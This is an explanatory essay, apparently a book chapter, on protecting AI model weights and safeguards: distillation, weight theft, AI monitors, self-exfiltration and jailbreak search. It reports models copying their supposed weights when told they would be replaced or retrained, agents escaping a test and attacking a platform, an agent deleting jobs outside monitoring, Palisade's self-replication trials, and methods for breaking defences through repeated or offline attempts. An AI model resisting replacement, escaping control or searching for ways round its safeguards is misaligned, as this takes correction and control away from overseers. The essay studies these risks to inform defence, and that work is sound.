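*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters article from June, describes a letter from Anthropic to two US senators. In the letter, Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. They allegedly used almost 25,000 accounts, averaging about 26 exchanges per account per day, which is no more than a busy programmer might make. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added.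 At its peak the campaign allegedly made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account, which is far more conspicuous than the earlier rate.

These allegations come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic says it is highly confident about who was responsible, but it relied largely on its own records, which outsiders can't check. OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports Google's description of one campaign that aimed over 100,000 prompts at its Gemini model. These complaints make it more credible that the practice is common, but they don't confirm any of Anthropic's counts. The article also notes that people have accused all three American companies of taking data for their own training, and that Anthropic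 agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Those accusations affect how much sympathy the companies deserve, but not how well distillation works.

Distillation copies abilities that show in the answers. Most of the campaigns targeted programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic reports from its own research that the gains can extend beyond the targeted abilities, and that distilled reasoning can help a model develop dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the exchanges contain little about either. The distiller doesn't get the weights, so they cannot study the original's internals or practise attacks on an exact duplicate. Distillation doesn't copy the safeguards either. Filters and account bans belong to the hosted service, and the new model will learn to refuse harmful requests only if its owner trains it to.

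The distiller also needs a base model, engineers and chips. A criminal with stolen weights needs only hardware to run the full model, whereas a distiller more or less has to be an AI developer already. It is hard to say how much the campaigns improved the Chinese models. Anthropic claims that these laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. It uses this claim to argue for chip export restrictions, which it has long supported, but gives no measurement of the effect on any particular model.

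Developers can make their models' answers less useful for training. Anthropic has Claude summarise its reasoning instead of showing it in full, and has a smaller model paraphrase some of the text Claude writes between steps of a task. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic tested these measures by training base models on real transcripts. The measures clearly reduced what the models gained in programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic calls the measures "not yet highly robust" against people trying to get round them. One laboratory allegedly sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract the reasoning, and built a larger campaign on the few that succeeded. Another, Zhipu (also called Z.AI), reportedly gave up on Anthropic's best-protected public model and switched to an older one and to a model from another American developer.

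If defenders stop distillation, nobody can get a model's abilities cheaply through its answers, so the weights become a more attractive target. Anthropic gives this as a further reason to expect more attempts to steal them.

### Each copy is another place to steal from

A developer needs copies of its model's weights to do its work, so it can't simply lock them away. RAND considers five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, service to the public, and use on customers' machines. An outside audit may add a sixth, as when the bank's engineers sent a copy of their assistant to a laboratory. RAND treats extra, less secure copies as a separate attack vector and advises developers to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems.

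If each of *n* sites independently has a chance *p* of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one site loses them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. In a hypothetical case with twenty sites and a 1 per cent risk at each, the combined risk is about 18 per cent. If one of those sites instead has a 10 per cent risk, the total rises to about 26 per cent. A careless research partner can therefore expose the weights even if the developer's main site has excellent security.

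The developer can avoid some of this by keeping the copy and giving the auditor access to it. RAND argues that most people who work with a model don't need to read its weights freely, so the developer can give them an interface that runs their experiments and returns only the results. For some research, the interface would have to return a lot of the model's internal activity, and the more data it returns, the more closely someone has to check it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw promise in confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even while a program is using it. A sound version would let a developer run a model on someone else's machine without letting the machine's owner read the weights. In mid-2024, RAND considered the technique too immature for production use.

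Even access without the weights is hard to track. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an outsider tipped off the company. The contractors had had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights, but Anthropic had failed to notice the problem for weeks before the tip. It then contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day.

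RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that developers cut the number to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical. Measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration were generally the most controversial.

### Whether AI labour makes security cheaper

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argued in 2024 that this cost could fall sharply. His essay, Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, concentrates on insiders, because most outside attackers first have to gain the means to impersonate one. Many good precautions against insiders are too laborious for people to carry out, or only move the problem to whoever watches the watchers. An AI developer, by definition, will have powerful AI around by the time its weights are worth the most.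 Shlegeris suggests four uses for it:

- An AI reads every command an employee types, blocks the most suspicious ones and passes the doubtful ones to a human.
- Employees give up dangerous permissions altogether and ask an AI administrator, in plain English, to do the task for them.
- An AI writes the long, tedious lists of exactly what each program and person may do, which most companies now skip.
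- When an automatic alarm goes off, an AI investigates, so that the security team no longer has to ignore most alarms for lack of time.

A spy could jailbreak the guard, but Shlegeris argues that they may not be able to practise on it. The company can catch and fire them on their first attempt, even if their hundredth would have worked. He admits that they could test ideas at home on publicly available models. His argument fails if the spy has a stolen copy of the guard to practise on, so the developer has to protect the guard's weights as carefully as those of its best model.

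He thinks it should be possible to drastically reduce the risk of insiders taking large amounts of data, but is "very unsure" whether the measures would radically reduce computer security risk overall. He also did not know whether 2024 models were good enough for the job.

Developers have since started using AI for some of this work. OpenAI told the Financial Times that AI is part of its layered protection, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, another Greek summary. Anthropic's August risk report describes in more detail a related task, in which AI monitors check the activity of AI agents inside the company. These monitors had not solved the older problem of incomplete coverage. ai.rud.is reports that they read all of the traffic in one category, a quarter in another, and 0.2 per cent or less in others. In one case an employee's agent started further agents that also ran outside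 this monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. The company found out because the jobs were missing.

Attackers can use the same labour. RAND sorts attackers into five classes on the assumption that a sophisticated operation takes money and a skilled team, but Anthropic reports that a political hacktivist and several unconnected criminals used AI to run campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. One attacker used a single stolen developer credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A defence built to stop one class of attacker may therefore soon face people from the class below with much the same abilities. Developers can still watch their own staff and systems from the inside, an advantage that Shlegeris's proposals use.

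They work only if the AI doing the monitoring is on the developer's side. In this essay, Shlegeris sets aside the possibility that this AI is trying to undermine the company's security. He thinks most of his argument would still hold if it were, but that the developer would need further measures, chiefly sting operations that tempt the AI to reveal its disloyalty.

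## Copies made by the AI itself

The AI administrator that Shlegeris proposes would work close to the weights it protects, which might include its own. If it were disloyal, it could copy them out of the building without help from a human thief. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, singled out this kind of escape in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023) from among the risky abilities that researchers had begun to measure, such as helping to develop bioweapons or persuading people.

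Leike's rule of thumb is that a developer controls a model as long as it runs on the developer's own servers. Once it runs elsewhere, the developer can only contact whoever operates those machines, and they may not answer. He thinks an escape is probably impossible to reverse, because backups are easy to make and very hard to track down. If a model is able to escape, the developer has to rely on it not trying to, which is much harder to check than whether security measures would stop it.

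### Escapes and events that resemble them

An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can do damage far away while its weights stay where they are, because it sends commands from the developer's machines. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, when they got out of a test and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The developer can end such an attack by switching off its own servers. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) lists breaking into other systems and breaking out of a test as things AIs have already done. It classes full escape as hypothetical but "perhaps nearby".

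Self-replication is a broader term that also covers agents copying weights they were given. An agent that installs an open-weight model on another machine makes one more copy, but nothing has escaped, because anyone could have downloaded the same files.

When a person steals a model, they decide where the copy goes and supply the hardware, while an AI that leaves by itself has to find hardware. Leike also considers a case that combines the two, in which someone instructs the model to copy itself out. For the security team this is the same breach, but the copy may then serve whoever gave the instruction.

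To persist outside, an AI has to manage five things, and the evidence for them is uneven:

1. **Reach its weights.** Experiments mostly skip this step. Researchers hand the AI the files, or tell it that some dummy files are its weights.
2. **Move them.** Agents have moved more than 100 gigabytes between test machines that had no limits on outgoing data.
3. **Find computing power.** Models do fairly well at simplified versions of buying it. Researchers have hardly tested whether models can find machines to break into on the open internet.
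4. **Run.** This has the best evidence, since copies installed by agents have answered queries and started further copies.
5. **Avoid removal.** This has the least, because in most experiments nobody was trying to remove anything.

### Palisade's chain of copies

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the middle steps in over 1,000 trials. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave an agent access to one machine that held a model's weights, and the address of a second machine with a planted security flaw. In a single prompt, they told the agent to break into the second machine and set up a working copy of the model there. A trial succeeded if the copy answered queries.

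The open-weight models, from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied themselves. The closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI ran on remote servers and had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B's instead.

| Model | Weights it copied | Trials without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 | 9 (19%) |
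| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 12 (33%) |

The percentages exclude refusals, which were common for some models. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 trials, so it produced a working copy in only 7 per cent of all trials. This low rate is not very reassuring, because anyone can easily remove refusals from an open-weight model.

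Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all took control of the second machine in nearly every trial, but they differed in how well they could then copy a model to it. Opus 4 transferred the weights in only 8 trials and got a copy working in 2. Opus 4.5 transferred the weights in 32 trials but mostly failed to get the copy working, and Opus 4.6 managed both. The improvement over nine months was therefore in the routine work of transferring and installing a large program. Customers want a programming assistant to be good at this, and developers will presumably keep improving it.

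The copies could continue the attack. Starting from machines that earlier agents had set up, Qwen3.5-122B made a working copy on a second target in 9 per cent of the trials in which it did not refuse, and on a third in 6 per cent. The researchers also started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, from there to Finland and from there to India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. They report only one such run, so the success rate of such chains is unknown.

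The targets were easy. Each had one flaw, no intrusion detection, and login details stored where a break-in would expose them, which Air and colleagues admit is rare in reality. They also told the agent which machine to attack and made sure that machine had suitable processors. They did not test whether the agent could find such machines that were both reachable and vulnerable, which they think would be the main obstacle in practice.

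Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, objected that the test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". According to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he also thinks that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in would be extremely conspicuous. Air and colleagues expect detection to be harder, because organisations that run AI often move large models. O'Reilly seems right about ordinary companies, but most of their machines could not run the model anyway. The machines that can run it tend to be in places where large transfers are routine. They are also expensive, so their owners have a reason to notice when somebody else is using them.

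How far such copies would spread depends on how long each one survives. If a copy makes *n* attempts before someone removes it, and each succeeds with probability *p*, it leaves *n* × *p* new copies on average. The population grows if that number is above 1 and dies out if it is below. In the experiment one replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. At one attempt an hour, a copy would make 240 attempts in 10 days, so the population would grow if more than 1 in 240 succeeded. The experiment's success rate of 6 per cent is far above this threshold, but nobody knows the rate for real, defended machines. If a security team removed every copy within a day, the threshold would rise to 1 in 24. The copies could also run out of suitable targets.

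The agent moved only public weights, and in some trials it downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of copying them. The smaller models needed only one processor, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Escaping from a guarded data centre would be harder for a closed frontier model, which would have to gain access to files its developer protects, move perhaps ten times as much data past any cap on transfers, and then find much more hardware.

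The experiment is more informative about people who release such agents on purpose, as criminals have long done with computer worms. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told the Guardian that we are rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy its own weights to thousands of computers. That looks plausible within a few years for an open-weight model controlled by a determined criminal, but for a closed model it assumes the one step that Palisade left out.

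Air and colleagues note that companies have meanwhile relaxed their own rules on replication. Anthropic's first safety policy treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version removed that trigger. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

### Tests of the parts

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests the steps separately. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on a set of 11 replication tasks, while two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time by summer 2025. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. UK AISI simulated such services where possible.

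The models of 2025 were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves and keeping their access. UK AISI considered them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an AI would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. For example, if an escape takes five steps and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of working, the escape succeeds about 8 per cent of the time. Ten attempts would give about a 55 per cent chance of at least one success, but only if earlier failures alerted nobody.

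Tests of this kind are most informative when a model fails them, because a model that can't do the component tasks very likely can't replicate itself. A developer can use such a failure to argue that its model is safe. UK AISI does not claim that a model which passes every part could replicate in practice. Palisade's later results suggest that installation is no longer the weak point it was in 2025. It is still unknown whether a model could keep its access while somebody tried to remove it.

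In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory studied what agents do when an ordinary job gives them a reason to copy themselves. They put 21 model variants, released between 2024 and mid-2025, in charge of an online service on a cluster of machines. They instructed the models to keep the service available, without mentioning copying, while an automatic process kept shutting down the service's instances.

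Eighteen of the 21 started new instances in at least some trials. Most started them within the same deployment (the group of instances that the process was shrinking), where they soon disappeared. Only seven ever set up a separate deployment that the process didn't affect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 70 per cent of trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 20 per cent of trials, and in 80 per cent it tried to start more than three instances.

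The agent had orders to keep a service running and found a way to do it, so Liu and colleagues' description of the separate deployment as an escape from the threat of termination seems too strong. All the new instances ran in a cluster the agent already had permission to use, and no weights left anyone's control. The experiment does give a reason to expect copying even when an agent has no wish to survive, since a harmless instruction was enough to produce it.

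### Whether an AI would try

Researchers have also staged situations that might lead a model to copy itself elsewhere. The *OpenAI o1 system card* of December 2024 describes one in which o1 read in memos that it was misaligned and that a new model would replace it. In 2 per cent of cases it tried to copy what it took to be its weights and overwrite the new model with them.

Air and colleagues cite a more extreme result from the same year. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its supposed weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. UK AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests by late 2025.

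So far, models seem to copy themselves only when the information available to them indicates that someone is about to change or replace them. But developers routinely change and replace their models, and the models can have access to information about this.

Air and colleagues add that companies now train models to work towards distant goals. An agent with a long task does better the longer it keeps running and the more resources it controls, so this training may produce a drive for self-preservation. This prediction has not yet been confirmed, and it leaves open what the AI would be preserving.

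### Whose success is a copy's escape?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical person in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen more instances of itself and brings in several other AIs. Three months later, FBI agents come to the door because something in this swarm has been using a defence contractor's network. The paper asks whether the eighteen instances are one agent or eighteen. It argues that an AI's goals are not reliably tied to a body, a model or an instance. A cluster of AIs may share goals, or its members may work against each other.

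Suppose one of the eighteen gets a copy of the weights out, and the developer deletes the others. Whether the others gained anything depends on what their goals were.

An AI that wants the world to have as much forest as possible loses little by being deleted if an escaped copy has the same aim and can plant just as many trees. It therefore has a reason to help the copy escape, stay behind and keep quiet. But an AI that wants its own session to continue, or wants to receive high scores itself, gains nothing from the escape, because the copy wants those things for itself. That AI might even report the plan if the developer offered to keep its session running in return.

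The threat of shutdown can therefore deter an AI that cares only about its own instance, but not the forest AI once a copy is safe. Instances of the forest AI are also poor guards for one another.

The forest AI has no particular attachment to its own weights either, since a different model with the same aim would serve it equally well. Collins (2026) reports in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* that agents tested by the company Irregular switched their underlying model unprompted, which at least doesn't suggest a strong attachment.

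Copies with the same weights can also end up with different aims. Arbel and colleagues count training, instructions and accumulated memories among the sources of an AI's goals. In Palisade's chain, each agent passed on the original prompt along with the weights, and without that prompt the next copy would have had no reason to attack anything. An AI that cares about results in the world therefore has to check that its copies still want what it wants. Arbel and colleagues expect AIs in charge of valuable resources to check this by testing any new AI they start before trusting it.

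Nobody knows which kind of aim, if either, present models have. Defenders would be wise to plan for aims about the world, because these give copies a reason to cooperate. Training on long tasks also seems more likely to produce such aims, since it rewards finished work regardless of which instance finishes it.

### What defenders lose and what they keep

The developer can't switch off, repair or monitor a copy that has escaped or been stolen. Leike adds that tighter security means fewer models escape, but those that do are more capable and can cause more harm.

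The developer still has an identical set of weights, provided it knows which version escaped. Its engineers can restore the model to the moment before the escape and run it through many situations it might meet outside, such as running out of money or getting an offer from a criminal. They can also test which systems it can break into and warn the owners. They shouldn't ask it to help with the search, since it may share the escaped copy's aims. Other instances of the model still working at the company are suspect for the same reason.

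What the developer learns about an escaped copy by studying the one in the laboratory goes out of date. Even if the escaped copy's weights never change, it collects notes and files that the developer never sees, and after a few months these may lead it to act quite differently from the laboratory copy.

Retraining could make the difference much larger, but Leike doubts that an escaped model could easily make itself smarter. Competing with the best developers would take a great many processors and world-class skill. The model also could not be sure that its retrained self would keep its aims, because nobody has solved the alignment problems involved. The forest AI therefore has a reason not to change its weights. If it leaves them unchanged, the developer's copy remains a good guide to its behavior, and the escaped AI falls behind newer models. Leike expects it to settle into a niche, possibly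 a criminal one, that pays its computing bills, where others may steal it again or customers may misuse it.

People who get hold of the escaped copy have no such reason to leave it alone. They could remove its refusals, as Lermen and colleagues did with Llama 2. The developer's copy would still show fairly well what the escaped model can do, but not which requests it will refuse. If they heavily retrained the escaped copy on new material, the developer's copy might show neither.

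The engineers can recover some of this by including retraining in the experiment, as Belrose suggested for AIs that keep learning. They can retrain their own copy in several ways a criminal might choose and see which habits and weaknesses survive every time. They would need samples of output from the copy at large to find out which retrained version most resembles it.

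## Replay and the search for attacks

Engineers use replay when they restore a model to the moment before it escaped. An exact repeat requires the same weights, text, files and random numbers as the first run. What the engineers learn depends on which of these they change.

| Use of replay | What stays the same | What changes | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a run | Everything, including the random numbers | Nothing | The calculation behind the original output |
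| Sampling again | Weights, text and files | The random numbers | How often the model behaves this way |
| Changing one detail | Everything else in the text and files | One sentence, document or instruction | Whether that detail causes the behaviour |
| Trying many inputs | The starting state | Whatever the model reads next | Which inputs produce the behaviour |

### Reconstructing a leak

Suppose the bank's assistant can look up accounts. A customer pastes in an email from her landlord, asks whether she can afford the deposit, and gets an answer that mentions how much money the landlord has. The bank has kept the conversation, the results of both lookups and the random numbers.

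The engineers first repeat the run without changing anything. The assistant gives the same reply, which suggests that nothing important is missing from the record. The engineers can now examine the model's internal activity at the point where it starts the second lookup. Then they run the conversation 200 times with fresh random numbers, and the assistant reveals the landlord's balance in 46 runs, or 23 per cent. Chance could easily shift this result by 6 percentage points either way, so the true rate probably lies between 17 and 29 per cent.

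Next the engineers change one detail at a time. Removing the customer's remark about her savings makes no difference. Removing the line in which the landlord gives his account number reduces the leaks to 1 in 200. To test whether the line matters only because it makes the email longer, they replace it with an equally long line about parking, and the leaks stay rare. They also put a stranger's account number into 50 unrelated conversations, and the assistant looks up the stranger's account in 9 of them. It seems to treat any account number it reads as one it may look up.

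Finally, they return to the point just before the customer's message, try 2,000 different messages there, and find that some phone numbers also set off a wrong lookup.

The engineers retrain the assistant and replay the original conversation another 200 times without a leak. That is encouraging, but an assistant that still leaked in 1.5 per cent of such conversations would get through 200 replays without a leak about one time in twenty. At that rate, a bank with 100,000 such conversations a year could expect 1,500 leaks. The bank should also change the lookup program so that it opens only the account of the customer in the conversation. This repair doesn't depend on the model, but without the replays the bank might not have known it was needed.

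### What a replay cannot restore

Without the saved random numbers, the engineers could sample the conversation again but not repeat it, and they might miss the failure. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that inputs that had jailbroken a model once worked only about 20 per cent of the time when sent again. At that rate, a single new sample will probably look normal, and ten will all look normal about 11 per cent of the time. Even saved random numbers don't guarantee an exact repeat, because processors can round their calculations slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they handle together. One such difference can change a word, and the two runs then diverge.

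Records also have gaps. A log that contains only the customer's messages and the assistant's replies leaves out the lookups, which were the mistake in this case. The bank may have deleted the transcript for privacy reasons, or its supplier may have retired the model.

Tools and websites cause a different problem. Engineers can record every answer a tool gave and feed it to the model again, which works as long as the model makes the same requests as before. If they change a detail, the model may open a web page that it didn't open in the original run. They have no recording of that page, and the live version may have changed since. Conversations with people have the same problem. If the assistant's second reply changes, the customer's recorded third message may no longer make sense as a response. The engineers then have to invent the page or the customer's message, which makes the test a simulation.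 As Samin pointed out, an AI that can recognise a simulation may behave differently in one.

These gaps matter less to someone looking for attacks. The bank needs to restore a particular past event and everything that surrounded it, but an attacker can start from any state in which the model will accept an input, such as a new chat window.

### How attempts add up

Say that each attempt has a probability *p* of getting past the safeguards, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no effect on the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is

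1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 0.001, an attacker whom the developer bans after 20 attempts has about a 2 per cent chance of success. The chance rises to about 63 per cent with 1,000 attempts and 95 per cent with 3,000.

Attempts to get past a human guard aren't independent, because she remembers the earlier ones. A model in a fresh session is no more likely to refuse the thousandth attempt than the first, so the developer has to use logs to detect repeated attempts. This works poorly if the attacker can open new accounts and spread 1,000 attempts over 50 of them. Anthropic has accused operators of using tens of thousands of accounts to distill Claude. A limit per account therefore achieves little unless the developer can tell which accounts belong to the same attacker.

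Hughes and colleagues tested repeated attempts on the leading models of 2024. They sent each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times with random superficial variations, which required no access to the weights. When they asked only once, without variations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6 per cent of the requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro with none. After 10,000 attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had complied with 78 per cent, Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50 per cent and GPT-4o with 89 per cent. Much of the increase came in the first 100 attempts, by which point Claude 3.5 Sonnet had complied with 41 per cent of the requests and GPT-4o with 50 per cent, at a cost of $9 for GPT-4o. The researchers checked every apparent success by hand. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the percentages are out of date, but they show that a model that refuses a request once may still comply when the request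 is repeated with small changes.

The experiment also helps defenders. Hughes and colleagues used the results of the first 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate after 10,000, and for text their predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. A developer could use this method to estimate the success rate of an attacker who makes ten times as many attempts as the developer tested. The predictions relied on a power law, in which the negative logarithm of the success rate shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law, so predictions far beyond the tested range are doubtful.

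### When the formula misleads

The simple formula doesn't give the success rate over many requests, because *p* differs from one request to the next. Suppose half of an attacker's requests each have a 1 per cent chance per attempt and the other half have no chance at all. The average chance is 0.5 per cent. If every request had that chance, 1,000 attempts at each would succeed for over 99 per cent of them. The actual figure is 50 per cent, because more attempts don't help with requests that have no chance. Developers therefore gain more from making the worst requests impossible than the average would suggest.

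Attempts also have to differ from each other. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that they can differ only through randomness in how the attacker words the request, or in the model or its defences. If the attacker sends the same words to a model that always picks the most likely next word, repeating the attempt produces the same result. Hughes and colleagues found that 500 such repetitions achieved hardly more than the first. With the usual randomness switched on, varying the request made 500 attempts between 3.5 and 22 times as successful as repeating it unchanged, depending on the model.

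Even unchanged requests can eventually succeed. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repetition alone appeared to work for 100 per cent of requests when the check looked only for phrases of refusal. The rate fell to 50 per cent when another model graded the content of the answers, and to 42 per cent in an informal reading by the researchers. The same formula explains part of this gap. If a grader wrongly counts 1 per cent of useless answers as successes, it will find at least one "success" among 500 useless answers more than 99 per cent of the time. A claim that an attack always works after enough attempts therefore needs a check of how successes were counted. But even the lowest of the three figures means that a model may later grant a request it first refused.

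### Searching on a copy

An attacker who makes the 1,000 attempts offline, on a copy, needs to send the live system only the input that worked. Let *t* be the chance of transfer, meaning the chance that an input which works on the copy also works on the live system. The attacker's first live attempt succeeds with probability *t*, however small *p* was. If *t* is 30 per cent, a single message has a 30 per cent chance of success, compared with 2 per cent for 20 online attempts. The attacker can also prepare several inputs. Even if *t* is only 10 per cent, 20 prepared inputs would give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success if they failed independently. Often they will fail together, for instance because the live service has a filter that the copy lacks.

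A copy also lets the attacker replay a promising input. Most of the jailbreaks that Hughes and colleagues found failed on the next try, and an attacker with access only to the live system would have to use up attempts to learn which ones are reliable. With a copy, the attacker can run each candidate hundreds of times and keep one that nearly always works. An AI with a copy of a system guarding against it could search the same way.

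Red teams, which attack their own organisation's systems so that it can fix them, have carried out the whole sequence. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a database of attacks on AI systems kept by an American non-profit research organisation, describes a case in which a red team used a valid account to get into a network, then found and took the target model's file and training data. The team prepared inputs offline that would mislead the model, confirmed through an exposed interface that they worked on the production system, and replayed them to reach its goal. AVID (2023), a similar database, identifies the team as Microsoft's AI red team and says it was trying to disrupt an internal service of Azure, the company's cloud business.

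At a security conference, Hyrum Anderson of Microsoft described what seems to be the same exercise. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models*, the target system assigned hardware to customers' requests, and the inputs overloaded it. In this account, however, the team rebuilt the system and practised on the reconstruction, with no mention of a stolen file.

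Either way could work, because attackers often don't need the original model. The Stanford lecture *AI security* describes the general finding that inputs that fool one model tend to fool another that does the same task, even if their developers trained them on different data. In one example from MITRE's database, researchers noticed that an email filter from the company Proofpoint left its scores in the headers of the messages it had checked. They sent many emails, collected the scores and trained their own imitation of the filter. By studying the imitation, they learned to write malicious emails that the real filter rated favourably. In another example from the database, researchers built a stand-in for Kaspersky's malware detector, and most of the malicious files they had adapted to evade it also got past the real product.

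All of these targets were classifiers, which only sort or score their inputs, and the attackers were researchers who meant no harm. A chatbot behind several filters is harder to imitate. But an AI guard is also a classifier, and if users can see whether it blocked their messages, as they can with many filters, they can use those results to build an imitation. The developer would still see the imitator's messages, though they may look like normal use.

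### What unlimited search can break

Developers of jailbreak defences have usually tested them on a fixed set of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who could adapt to them. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

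| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat the user's real instructions | Above 95% (known attacks: as low as 1%) |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% (known attacks: 2%) |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text with a separate model | Above 90% |
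| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text with a separate model | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time with a hidden task and compares the two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how the defence works |

The attackers in this study could make unlimited attempts without being banned. When attacking filters, they also saw the filter's confidence score after each attempt, so they could tell whether they were getting closer. These are the conditions of an offline search. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power and did not ask how much effort each defence took to break. Their results therefore show that a patient attacker with a copy can break these defences. The results are weaker evidence about an attacker who has 20 attempts on a monitored service, and Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unskilled or opportunistic users.

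They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selection of the tasks, an automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while the humans as a group succeeded in all of them, with less information about the target. Attacks that use the model's weights to calculate which change of wording would help most were the least reliable in the study. In 2025, an attacker with a copy therefore seems to have gained more from unlimited private attempts than from seeing the weights.

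This may be changing. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov and colleagues gave AI agents more than 30 published attack methods that use a model's weights, and had them write better ones. An agent would read the earlier results, write a new search program and test it within a fixed computing budget, repeating this for about a hundred rounds.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that checks whether messages to or from another model are safe. The researchers tested the resulting methods on 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the agents had not worked with. The best published method got 48 per cent of the requests past the filter, while methods from two separate agent runs got 75 and 80 per cent past it. In a second experiment, the agents developed their methods on small models, using the meaningless task of forcing a model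 to output random words. The best of these methods then succeeded in all 50 prompt injection tests on a much larger model that its developer had trained to resist such attacks. The best earlier method had succeeded in 82 per cent of the tests.

The search program carried over from the small models to the large one, but an attacker still has to run it on the target's own weights to find an input that works there. Keeping weights private therefore protects developers from direct use of these methods, though not from inputs that transfer from a similar open model. A bank that uses a public model such as GPT-OSS-Safeguard as its guard lacks this protection because any attacker can download the same model.

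The agents produced few original methods. They mostly combined and tuned parts of existing ones, and they did much worse when they started without the collection. Panfilov and colleagues have published all of the new methods, so the next agent will start from a better collection. They argue that developers should use the same process to test every new defence.

Finding a jailbreak on live services with strong safeguards has become more work. UK AISI reported in late 2025 that its experts had found universal jailbreaks, which work for many harmful requests, in every system they had tested. But for biological misuse, the time this took had risen from minutes to several hours between two models released six months apart. Several hours of expert work will discourage a curious teenager, but not a state or a well-funded criminal group. Rescorla (2026) concludes that it is not practical to stop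 sophisticated users from misusing a model.

### Why openness helps cryptography and hurts models

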